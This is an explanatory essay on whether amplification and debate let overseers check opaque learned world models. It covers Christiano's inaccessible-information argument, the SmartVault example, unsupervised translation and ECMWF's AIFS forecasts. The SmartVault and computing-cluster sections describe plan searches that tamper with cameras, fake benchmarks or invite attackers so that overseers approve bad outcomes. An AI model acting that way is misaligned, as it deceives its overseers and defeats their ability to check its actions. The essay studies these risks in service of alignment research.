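# Can the Predictions of Opaque Learned World Models Be Broken Down for Human Checking by Amplification and Debate?

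## Learned world models, amplification and debate

A learned world model is a program that predicts what will happen next. Engineers train it on observations such as video, sensor readings or text instead of writing its rules by hand. Such a model is often opaque because people can test its predictions but cannot see how it reached them. This makes work harder for the overseer, the person who must judge the model's answers or plans, alone or with AI assistants. Amplification and debate, both published in 2018, are methods for helping an overseer judge answers that are too hard to judge unaided. Each breaks a hard question into parts that a person can check. Paul Christiano, who helped devise both methods, argued in 2020 and 2021 that they would eventually fail on learned world models because the work of finding such a model does not divide into parts.

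### How a model learns to predict

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for anything from a video generator to a robot's simulator, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out. The kind at issue here takes a history of observations and a proposed action, and outputs a probability for each possible next observation. Training looks for the model that gives the highest probability to what in fact came next:

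$$\max_{\theta} \sum \log p_{\theta}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $h_t$ is everything observed and done so far, $a_t$ is the current action, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The usual way to find good weights is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and calculates how a tiny change in each one would alter the score on a batch of examples. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats the calculation and adjustment many times. No step requires an explanation or compares the model's internals with the true state of the world.

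Even so, the model may come to represent things that it never observes. Suppose a video shows someone putting a cup behind a cereal box. A model that keeps no record of the cup will predict badly when a hand takes the box away. Zhu writes out the general reason. Take a single known environment with a finite number of possible hidden states, and write $s$ for the state now and $s'$ for the state one step later. The correct probability for the next observation is then

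$$\sum_{s,\,s'} \Pr(s \mid h_t)\;\Pr(s' \mid s, a_t)\;\Pr(o_{t+1} \mid s')$$

From left to right, the terms describe how likely each hidden state is given the history, how that state will change, and what the camera would then record. A model that closely approximates this average must be sensitive to the hidden facts that affect later observations. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires, in its definition of a latent world model, that the internal state summarise aspects of the world beyond the current observation. But the internal state need not match the true state item by item, as Zhu notes, and a hidden fact that never affects any observation has no influence on the weights.

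Similar results have been proved for agents, meaning systems that act to reach goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and also covers agents that act partly at random, though the world model that can be recovered from them is less accurate. These results establish that the agent contains the predictive information, but they do not put it in a form that a person can read.

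Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes a thought experiment in which a society has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, and trains a neural network on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The network predicts the planets' positions far ahead, but nobody can read the law of gravity off its weights. Flint presumed that the law would still be somewhere in the network, since it is surely the most compact way to make the predictions.

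Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, and the presumption was wrong there. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits, and it predicted trajectories accurately even for solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples labelled with the gravitational force on the planet. A model that based its predictions on Newtonian mechanics should learn to predict forces quickly, but this one produced poor force vectors. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit those vectors, they found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which part of the data they used.

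The failure depended on the model's design. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer continuous coordinates instead of sorting positions into 7,000 separate bins, as the earlier model had, and added noise to the training data to keep errors from accumulating. Their model fitted ellipses to the orbits, much as Kepler did, when it could use a long stretch of past positions, but came to represent forces when they restricted it to the immediate past. Accurate prediction is thus rather weak evidence about which hidden quantities a model represents, and an overseer who sees only good forecasts cannot tell whether the model is fitting ellipses or representing forces.

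### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the standard example of the problem. A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can combine in complicated ways to stop a robbery. People can watch the room through a camera but do not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI does. The AI's core is a predictor, a learned world model that takes the camera feed so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will record. People rate predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

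The people rate only the videos, and many of the action sequences are far too complicated for them to follow. The search may therefore find a plan that loses the diamond but leaves a convincing fake in front of the camera, or one that feeds the camera a false picture. This is called sensor tampering, where the measurements look good but the situation they measure is bad. It can happen without malice anywhere in the system, because a good enough fake gets the same rating as the real diamond.

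More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with that answer, partly because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any number of sensors, and partly because people would have to keep adding equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Whether the stone on the pedestal is real is an off-screen fact, meaning one that the overseer's sensors do not show. The report argues that the predictor must in some sense "know" such facts, because a correct forecast of a doctored camera feed has to take the doctoring into account. This argument is persuasive when the tampering shapes the video, but less so for a detail that affects no later frame, since a shortcut can sometimes predict as well as the true mechanism, as with the planetary models. Still, if the predictor does represent the swap, the overseer lacks the information that would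 change the verdict on the plan. Christiano uses the term "inaccessible information" for knowledge of this kind, which people can neither check nor obtain by ordinary training on things they can check.

### Amplification

The overseer's trouble with the SmartVault is that the plans are too hard to judge directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a general remedy for tasks like that. A person works with several copies of a model, and the model learns from what they achieve together:

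1. The person takes a question and splits off a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the model answers it. The person asks further subquestions in the light of the reply, up to a fixed number.
3. The person combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. Engineers train the model to give that answer directly, from the question alone.
5. The improved model becomes the assistant, and the cycle starts again.

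At first the model's answers are random and the person does all the work. Once the model can answer simple questions, the person can use it to help answer slightly harder ones, and so on. To save time, another model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. The paper sketches an example in which the person compares two public transit designs. The person would ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks. The question about cost would lead to one about construction, which would lead to a search for comparable projects and an estimate of how this one differs.

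Amplification and debate both depend on decomposition, which means breaking a claim or question into smaller ones that together settle it and that somebody can check. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* uses the term "factored cognition hypothesis" for the assumption that every question can be broken down this way. It warns that if the hypothesis fails at a single level of difficulty, the model's progress may stop there.

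The 2018 experiments give limited support. Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic puzzles. One was to apply a reshuffling of 64 items many times, which is easy to split because applying it 2*k* times is the same as applying it *k* times and then *k* times again. Amplification learned the puzzles almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that does the splitting, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. However, a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

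Amplification trains a model on answers that people helped check, but the trained model is itself opaque. Engineers discard the decomposition after training, and the model may reach its answers in a completely different way, including by rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the team of assistants with a contest between two copies of a model. Each copy answers the same question, and the two then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit or one resigns. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The contest is zero-sum, and training reinforces whatever wins.

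Debate is useful because it narrows a disagreement. Suppose a debater supports its answer with a four-step argument, and its opponent says the third step is false. The debater then has to defend only that step. The opponent disputes one of the smaller steps within it, and the process repeats until they reach a point the judge can check. Under the rules in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, a debater who changes the subject loses. If the last point holds up, the judge accepts the whole argument, because the opponent could have attacked any part of it and chose this one. This inference depends on the opponent's skill, since a weak opponent may miss a flaw.

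Irving and colleagues base debate on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. In a first small test, the judge was a neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them, so every dispute ended in pixels the judge could see.

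The question of where to go on holiday shows how similar amplification and debate are. Irving and colleagues use it as an example, and Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, applied both methods to it in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The question "Where should I go?" can be treated as the top of a tree. Below it are questions about the climate I like, the price of flights and whether I can make the trip in time. Below the last of these are questions about whether I need a passport and how long a new one takes.

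In amplification, a person asking "where should I go?" might have one assistant look up fares, another climates and a third travel rules, then weigh their replies and choose Bali. The model then trains on the question and that answer, so in a later round it can answer such a question directly, as one step in a larger plan.

In debate, one side proposes Alaska for my vacation and the other proposes Bali. Bali leads at first because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that my passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that the expedited service takes two weeks. I can look that up. If it is true and I leave in a month, Bali wins without either side having discussed beaches or fares.

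Both procedures therefore work on the same tree. Each round of amplification covers a question and the branches directly below it, while a debate follows a single path from top to bottom. In amplification I have to think of the passport myself, or train a model that will, whereas in debate the opponent has a strong incentive to bring it up. Irving and colleagues add that a two-statement debate can find the best destination whenever the judge can rank any two places, because the second debater can always win by naming a better place. An amplification tree needs more levels as the list of places grows. Their theorems about what idealised debates can decide suggest that the two methods can solve a similar range of problems.

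### What there is to break down

The holiday question is easy to break down because someone can look up each answer at the bottom of the tree. With the SmartVault, it is less obvious what to break down. Suppose the predictor forecasts that, under a certain plan, the camera will show a diamond on the pedestal at midnight. An overseer could try to break down the computation that produced this forecast, the evidence for trusting the predictor, or the claim that the real diamond will be there.

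A learned predictor's computation is a long chain of multiplications and additions, so it can be broken down into small steps. Irving and colleagues describe how debaters can settle the outcome of a long deterministic simulation. One debater states the result at the end and at the midpoint, the other names the half that contains an error, and they keep halving until a single step remains for the judge to check. The same method could be applied to a neural network's arithmetic. But an overseer who confirmed every step would learn only that the predictor outputs this forecast. They would not know whether the forecast was correct or what any of the intermediate numbers represented.

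The evidence for the predictor is different. We trust its weights over others because they gave good predictions across an enormous body of recorded video. Barnes told AXRP that debate handles claims of this form badly, or at least very inefficiently, where a rule of thumb seems reasonable in advance and has worked on all the training data. To check such a claim, the judge would have to go through the data, which nobody can do every time one comes up. Christiano's objection to amplification and debate starts from this problem.

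The claim about the diamond concerns the vault, so one might settle it without looking inside the predictor. It divides into smaller claims about whether anyone will open the case, where the diamond will be at eleven o'clock, and whether the stone on the pedestal will weigh what it weighs now. Debaters could argue over these as they argued over the passport, provided the argument ends in something the judge can observe. Irving and colleagues note that debating a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the SmartVault, however, the overseer has to judge the plan before anyone carries it out, and so cannot check the prediction by weighing the stone at midnight.

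Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A predictor may make no arithmetic errors and still have a poor record. Another may predict video perfectly without showing whether the stone is glass, since a good fake and a diamond produce the same pixels. An inspector could identify the stone by weighing it the next morning, without learning anything about why the predictor works.

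## The argument that a learned world model cannot be broken into checkable parts

A predictor can learn a great deal that people have no way to ask for, and Christiano argues that amplification and debate will not recover all of it. He starts by distinguishing between information that people can get from a model and information that they cannot.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

Christiano counts a fact as accessible if people can reach it through direct checking and transfer, applied repeatedly if necessary, and as inaccessible otherwise. Direct checking can use other accessible facts, and a single check at some point during training is enough. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible because someone can wait and listen, but nobody can check what she is thinking. Transfer happens when the simplest model that correctly answers checkable questions also correctly answers questions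 that nobody checks. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might predict the next year equally well if it had learned the real physics.

Christiano considers transfer unreliable and does not know whether it would work even for long-range predictions. He thinks it is unlikely to work in Alice's case. A model that predicts her words may have learned nearly everything it needs to represent her thoughts, but training on her words does not require it to learn the last step, which is describing those thoughts to someone else.

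Amplification and debate try to extend direct checking. The definition already allows for a tree of questions like the one about the holiday, because a check may rely on other accessible facts, which may rely on others in turn. If such trees could reach everything a predictor represents, nothing would be inaccessible. Christiano is less worried about scientific hypotheses, which are usually simple, but he expects the trees to miss knowledge that resembles intuition. For example, someone who judges that one tower of cards is more stable than another may have little to offer in support, except that such judgements, built up over a long time, have usually been right.

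### Why the search does not divide

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which amplification and debate could fail. An AI watches many videos, and gradient descent searches through possible physical models until it finds a good one, perhaps an untidy mixture of low-level physics and high-level abstractions. The model predicts what cameras will record and also off-screen facts, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are valuable and have no close substitute. The search that found the model took far more work than the AI can do when it answers a question, and its intermediate results were too numerous and complex to store in the AI's weights. Christiano therefore sees no way to divide the search among assistants or debaters, so overseers must either use a model they cannot check or do without it.

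This is a worst-case argument. Christiano wants methods that work whatever neural networks learn, so he rejects a method once he can tell a plausible story in which it fails. He treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not. Such a story shows that amplification and debate are not guaranteed to work, but it doesn't estimate how often they would fail.

Part of the work does divide. Suppose that someone already has a candidate model $M$ and wants to know how well the data $D$ support it. Bayes' rule gives

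$$\log \Pr(M \mid D) = \log \Pr(M) + \sum_t \log \Pr(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, M) + \text{constant}$$

The sum has one term for each observation, so one assistant can add up the terms for the first half of the data and another the terms for the second half, and each needs to report only one number. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) describes a hopeful case in which the predictor reasons from a few axioms, for example that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Overseers who can see the training data can calculate how probable the axioms make that data, conclude that the axioms are likely to be true, and then follow the predictor's deductions themselves.

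They can do this only because they already have the axioms. During the search, nobody knows which model will fit best, so an assistant who has read half the data must report something that will be useful whichever model the other half supports. This is easy for some problems. To find an average, each assistant reports a total and a count, and to fit a straight line, each reports five sums. Combining the reports gives exactly the same answer as one person reading all the data. Nobody knows of an equally compact and exact summary for fitting a large neural network.

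Christiano once hoped that learning could take place inside the tree of questions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under *My research methodology* that people had raised similar objections to amplification in about 2016. They had asked how a team could translate between two languages when each member knew only one, or how it could reproduce a brilliant flash of insight. Shah thought the argument about inaccessible information was clearer and more general than these objections, but not fundamentally different.

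In reply, Christiano recalled discussing the translation example at a workshop, probably in 2016. At the time he thought amplification might do the learning itself, and that the large open problem was keeping the process safe. He then came to think that amplification would at best supply better starting beliefs, which evidence would still have to update. Until mid-2017 he thought it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he believed it needed more fundamental additions. He remembered that Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the debate paper, was less worried, partly because Irving wanted a method that was good enough in practice.

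The reply also explains what goes wrong when learning takes place inside the tree. The final answer depends on summaries of each part of the data, and Christiano thinks that these are too large for the model to memorise and too expensive for it to work out again when someone asks a question. Some invented numbers give a sense of the scale. Suppose there are a trillion observations and one assistant can digest a million of them. The tree then has a million leaves, and joining them in pairs takes about a million merges. If each merge leaves a summary a thousandth the size of the model, and the model's size is $P$, the summaries add up to

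$$10^6 \times \frac{P}{10^3} = 10^3\,P$$

or about a thousand times the size of the model. Counting the leaves' own summaries would double this. In amplification, a copy of the model has to answer subquestions such as "What did the second half of the data show?" from its weights alone. It cannot have memorised a thousand times its own size, and to read the data again would be to repeat much of the training for the sake of one answer.

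The result depends heavily on how small the summaries can be. If each were a billionth the size of the model, all the merges would take up only a thousandth of its size, and the model could probably memorise them. Engineers could also keep the larger collection on disk. But for a model with a trillion weights, a summary a thousandth of its size contains a billion numbers. No person could read the two summaries in a merge, so checking each merge would require a further tree. Christiano conceded in the same reply that it was not "super obvious" that the approach must fail, and that he and his colleagues had not written up very clean arguments. He also suspected that very large trees would fail even if a model could memorise them, because of obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the flaw.

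Another reader of the post asked whether the model has to deduce physics afresh each time it runs. If it does not, an assistant should be able to examine the physics the model has already learned. The trained model does contain the physics, or something that predicts about as well, but not the evidence for it, because the finished weights do not record which examples favoured one setting over another or how the alternatives performed. An assistant built from the model may be able to predict how light will pass through the stone in the SmartVault, and perhaps even state the rule it uses, but it needs the data to show the judge why the rule should be believed. The judge can test the rule on a few new cases, but this mainly supports its predictions about things people can see, and the dispute is about things they cannot see.

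### Translation without a bilingual speaker

Christiano's clearest example involves Klingon, an alien language from *Star Trek*. Suppose engineers train a language model on large amounts of English and Klingon text. No passage exists in both languages, and nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each, so it presumably has much of what it would need to translate, but the engineers cannot tell a good translation from a bad one.

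Suppose two debaters disagree over whether the word *qapla* means "great success" or "minor success". They can point to passages where it appears, but each passage is weak evidence, since people may shout the same word after winning a war or mending a door. If a typical passage multiplies the odds in favour of "great success" by 1.01, moving from even odds to a thousand to one takes about 700 independent passages.

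The debaters could try the halving method that settles disputes about long calculations. One claims that the first 350 passages favour "great success" by about 32 to 1, and that the other 350 do the same. The opponent disputes one half, then one half of that, and so on until they reach a single passage after at most ten rounds. One debater says it multiplies the odds by 1.01, and the other says 0.99. No judge could tell which is right by reading the passage.

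This judge cannot read the passage anyway. The debaters must agree on what its other words mean before they can work out what it suggests about *qapla*, and the evidence for those meanings is scattered across the corpus in the same way, so the smaller questions are no easier than the original one. The debaters may also be unable to cite the right passages. People who can translate between Spanish and English do not remember every document that gave them their sense of a word, and a language model need not remember them either.

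One might suspect that the debaters are arguing about nothing, because unmatched texts could never settle what a word means. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, prove that under certain conditions they can. The work is part of an effort to understand sperm whales. The learner has texts in an unknown language, a set of candidate translators, and a prior, which rates how plausible any English text would be as a translation. It chooses the translator whose output is the most plausible overall:

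$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{\rho(f_{\theta}(x_i))}$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ are the texts, $f_\theta$ is a candidate translator and $\rho$ is the prior. An error is any departure from a hypothetical correct translator, pictured as a mermaid fluent in English and whale.

They illustrate the idea with Welsh. Suppose the English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea", and the Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* appears in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as only "sharks" does in English, so it probably means "sharks". *Eog* is the other noun that appears with *siarc*, so it should mean "salmon", which leaves "herring" for *bennog*. Each step depends on the pattern of the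 whole collection.

In a random version of this puzzle, English has $n$ concepts, each of which takes part in $d$ facts on average. The unknown language has $r$ of the concepts, and $\alpha$ measures how far the two languages agree about the facts. With at least 99% probability, a learner that sees $m$ sentences has an error rate of at most

$$C\left(\frac{\log n}{d\,\alpha^2} + \sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m\,\alpha^2}}\right)$$

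Here $C$ is a fixed constant. More text shrinks the second term but not the first. Even with unlimited text, the learner may confuse two groups of concepts whose facts form the same pattern. The first term shrinks as $d$ grows, so a language that expresses more facts about each concept is easier to translate and needs less common ground with English. The proof requires that the correct translator is among the candidates, that the prior never rules out a correct translation, and that every candidate translates each concept the same way wherever it appears. In small simulations with made-up languages, richer languages were easier to translate accurately.

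Goldwasser and colleagues also show how further text can expose a wrong translation. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to estimate how probable various English texts were. One translator mistranslated an opening paragraph, putting "ocean basin" where the speaker had said "reef". On its own, the wrong paragraph was about as probable as the right one. When the next paragraph mentioned sea turtles at the reef, the correct version of the two paragraphs together was about 10,000 times more probable than the version with the error. Repeating the error in the second paragraph would not make the translation plausible, because turtles do not live deep in ocean basins. With enough text, a translator that is badly wrong should contradict itself or known facts.

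These results support Christiano's description of the evidence, but they also show that the correct translation need not be a matter of opinion. The score is a sum over texts, so assistants could divide up the work of comparing two complete translators. But somebody would have to find the translators first, and the theorems do not provide an efficient way to do that. Christiano and colleagues mention a form of debate in which each side proposes an entire model and the judge tests both on the training data. They point out that a single move in such a debate would be about as large as the debater's own weights.

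Overseers who already have a translator can at least test it as a whole. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose translating a conversation turn by turn and measuring how often the turns make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. In experiments on constructed languages and human languages with little available text, the results correlated highly with a standard score based on reference translations. This test could expose a translator that invents fluent nonsense. It would be less useful for catching a mistranslation of *qapla*, since a conversation in which every great success becomes a minor one would still mostly make sense in order. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

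### Gradient descent and science

The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues restates the argument in terms of resources. It assumes, in favor of amplification and debate, that these methods succeed in training AI assistants that carry out scientific work and describe the results as honestly as their abilities and resources allow. This assumption rules out objections about dishonest debaters or hidden flaws. Christiano had spent some time on such obstacles and thought the most severe difficulties were those that remained even under this assumption.

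"Doing science" here means anything people do to improve their picture of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. AI assistants could make it much faster, but people would still adopt only the changes they understood. Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the predictions, whether or not people understand them. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect the two processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort. Science may take less effort for some subjects, but for others, such as how proteins fold, training a network to predict the result may take far less effort than training one that can also explain it.

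The difference in cost matters because the goal is a competitive method, one that uses only slightly more computation than the unsafe system it replaces. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor costs $100 million to train, and the overseers have another $10 million to spend on understanding what it has learned. If a full understanding would cost $1 billion, they will run out of money long before they reach it. What they miss might include a fact about transistors that lets a plan corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The search could then find a plan that uses this fact to alter the camera feed, and the overseers and their assistants would examine the plan as well as their budget allowed and find nothing wrong.

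Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample would be defeated by a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. They did not see how anyone would make that argument, but they did not prove it impossible. A great deal also depends on how much overhead safety adds. *My research methodology* notes that even a proof that this overhead is limited would leave open whether the safe method needs 1.01 times the resources of the unsafe one or 101 times. Only experiments can settle the actual figure.

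### Too expensive to explain, or impossible

Overseers may lack an explanation because finding one takes more resources than they have, or because no explanation that people could understand exists. Christiano raises both possibilities in *Towards formalizing universality* with the example of a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. The program builds a table in which each row and each column stands for a proposition, and each entry gives the chance that two propositions are both true. Known facts limit the entries. For example, if two propositions together imply a third, the chance that the first two are both true cannot exceed the chance that the first and third are. The program picks the table with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, among those that respect these limits, and uses the top left entry as its forecast.

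A record of good forecasts directly supports only the corner entry, but one could read the other entries as beliefs about many things that nobody has checked. Christiano can give a rough mathematical argument for why these beliefs should tend to be accurate. He doubts that overseers could rely on having such an argument, because it might be much harder to find than the program itself, and a version that people could follow might be much longer than the program. A better search or more computation could reduce both problems. He also doubts that every good way of reasoning has a clean, understandable argument in its favour. In some cases people might be able to say only that the method has worked.

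In 2019 Christiano still thought that overseers might come to trust the other entries indirectly. They would look for an interpretation of the rows that translated the program's limits into facts they already knew. An interpretation that also explained why the forecasts were right would be more credible than one that treated the match with known facts as a coincidence. He hoped that finding such an interpretation would not be much harder than finding the program, though he called the discussion "pretty speculative".

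The case against amplification and debate requires only the claim that explaining the model takes too many resources, which is also better supported than the claim that no explanation exists. If an explanation exists but takes ten times the resources of the model itself, overseers with limited resources are no better off than if there were none. Nonexistence is much harder to establish, since a failure to find an explanation may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place.

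Even the claim about how much work is needed is incomplete, because finding a model and understanding it are different tasks. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules unaided, but people who could read the code and watch it run might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. Christiano and colleagues want to be able to describe how people would recognise the correct match for any model, including one that has no separate part for a diamond, so they do not rely on this hope.

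## Trusting or distrusting a model that cannot be checked

When a predictor has an excellent record but neither overseers nor their assistants can feasibly find out why it works, Christiano argues that either relying on it or refusing to use it can go badly. Overseers who refuse lose predictions they cannot get any other way, so they fall behind people who use the model. But if they rely on it, they may approve a plan in which computers outside their view take over the cameras and show them convincing fake footage.

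### What refusing costs

In 2020 Christiano argued that inaccessible information is dangerous when three conditions hold: people care about facts they cannot access, those facts give an advantage to anyone who can use them, and some AI systems can use them to pursue ambitious long-term goals that conflict with human flourishing. If only the first two held, people would only miss an opportunity.

Christiano doubts that any accessible quantity captures everything people want. Someone who cared only about living as long as possible could ask an AI for the plan that gives the longest life, provided their life expectancy was accessible. Everyone else could use AI only to gain resources and stay safe for now, and leave the larger questions for later. But they would still need to know which plan would really leave them in a good position next year. That depends on what technologies will be valuable,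 what the political situation is, and whether somebody is manipulating them.

To show how much this could matter, Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B test. It tries two versions of something on different customers and keeps the one that scores better on an easily checked measure. The company would use up every resource it could not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out, it would do no useful research, and eventually nobody would want to work there. If each winning change raised sales per visitor by 1% and reduced the company's remaining goodwill by 2%, then after fifty such changes sales per visitor would be up by 64% and almost two thirds of the goodwill would be gone, even though every test had correctly identified the version with higher sales per visitor.

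The example makes it plausible that people who can see only measurable results would do worse than rivals who can see more, but it does not show how much worse. Real companies have managers who notice when the code is getting bad, and overseers would have some judgement too.

The last condition is easier to meet than it may seem. To benefit from a model's hidden knowledge, people need access to one particular quantity, how well things are going for them. A dangerous system needs only some accessible long-term goal that more influence would help it achieve, such as increasing the number of paperclips in the world. Somebody would also have to build such a system, on purpose or by accident. Christiano treats the likelihood of that and the size of the resulting harm as separate questions.

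### A prediction and a plan

Overseers who decide to trust the model might only believe its forecast of what a plan will do, or they might also carry out whichever plan a search over its forecasts ranks highest. Carrying out that plan is much riskier, even if every forecast is correct.

Suppose there are ten million plans for guarding the diamond in the SmartVault, and ten of them tamper with the cameras. Those ten score highest, because a staged video can look better than anything that could really happen. A search for the highest-scoring plan would therefore always choose a tampering plan, while a random pick would choose one only one time in a million.

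A partial search falls in between. If it scores $n$ plans drawn at random, the chance that at least one of them tampers with the cameras is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{10^7}\right)^{10}$$

The risk is 0.1% for a thousand plans, about 65% for a million, and 99.9% for five million. The predictor is the same in each case, so the risk grows because the search covers more plans.

A tampering plan can fool the overseers even if the predictor makes no error. The predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond on the pedestal, and the camera does show one. If the predictor had overrated a bad plan, the overseers would find out when the real video differed from the forecast. With tampering, the video matches the forecast and counts as another correct prediction. A more accurate predictor can make the problem worse, because a crude one would not foresee that an odd sequence of actions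 ends in a perfect fake, and the search would have no reason to prefer that sequence.

Overseers also cannot rely on spot checks. Even if they investigated 10,000 of the plans at random and learned the truth about each, they would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten.

The assumption that the tampering plans score highest matters a great deal. If a million honest plans earned the same top score and the search broke ties at random, it would choose a tampering plan only about once in 100,000 times, which is ten times as often as picking blindly but far from certain failure. The danger is greatest when a fake can beat every honest result. *My research methodology* describes such a case, in which an AI designs a computing cluster and people judge the design by its benchmark results. The AI might choose configuration settings that create a security hole nobody understands, or send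 an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The benchmarks could then show any speed, including speeds no honest design could match. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and might take a long time.

### Trust by track record

People often trust things they cannot explain because those things have worked before. Weather forecasting is probably the best current example with learned world models. On 25 February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to its member states' weather services, put a machine-learned model called AIFS into regular use alongside its physics-based model, IFS. According to ECMWF, no international meteorological centre had previously made a global data-driven model part of its operational service. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% on some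 measures and about a thousand times less energy use per forecast.

The case for using AIFS rests on comparing its forecasts with what happened. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based model. An advisory committee of ECMWF's member states welcomed the verification information ECMWF had published "to help users build trust". The comparisons also show where users should be careful. AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based model but tends to underestimate their strength, and the committee noted a small loss of skill over the preceding year.

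Checking also exposed a fault in the rainfall forecasts, and forecasters could see it without knowing which weights were responsible. ECMWF (2026) recalls in a set of slides that the first version performed very well initially, but that a problem it calls "Rain Pox!" then appeared. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the new version, released in August 2025, six months after the launch, has physical constraints that substantially improved the rainfall forecasts.

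On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced the model with a second version, which it says also beats the physics-based model at predicting snow cover and waves several days ahead. But it has kept the physics-based model, which runs on a finer grid (9 km rather than 31 km). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls that model indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system.

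Other weather services are also cautious. The UK Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* describes physics-based models as the foundation of its forecasts and AI as a complement, and says that its scientists are assessing Google's WeatherNext 3 in experimental settings. The US National Weather Service runs several AI models, including a hybrid with its traditional system, but FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction* notes that AI forecasts can be limited in extreme weather.

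A good record can justify a great deal of trust, and one can estimate how much. If a method has never failed in $n$ independent trials, and each new trial is like the old ones, the highest failure rate $p$ that remains reasonably consistent with the record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three thousand days without a serious failure would therefore support a daily failure rate below about one in a thousand. To rule out a tampering rate of one in a million among the SmartVault plans, people would have to carry out about three million randomly chosen plans and check the diamond after each. Even then, the result would apply to another randomly chosen plan, not to the one at the top of the list.

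Weather forecasts also have advantages that the SmartVault lacks. Predicting a storm does not change its course, and nobody searches through millions of possible forecasts for the most pleasing one and then makes it happen. A forecast can be checked against the weather on the day it covers. It can also be compared with another model's forecast, whereas Christiano's example concerns predictions without a close substitute. AIFS depends on the physics-based system for its starting point, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a short forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental alternative that predicts directly from observations.

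Even within weather forecasting, a track record takes longer to build for longer-range forecasts. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes an experimental ECMWF model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. A year contains only eight complete six-week periods, so users will need years to learn as much about those forecasts at any one place as they can learn about next-day temperature forecasts in a few weeks.

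Other claims never build up such a record. If nobody ever finds out what a distant computer was running, a model's statements about it can't be counted as right or wrong. The same is true of predictions about plans that nobody carries out. A record also comes too late for an irreversible disaster, because the first failure does the permanent damage. The imaginary society in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* has good reason to trust its network about where the planets will appear, but this gives it little reason to trust what the network might imply about forces. The transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the orbits well and got the forces wrong.

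### Using the model without relying on it

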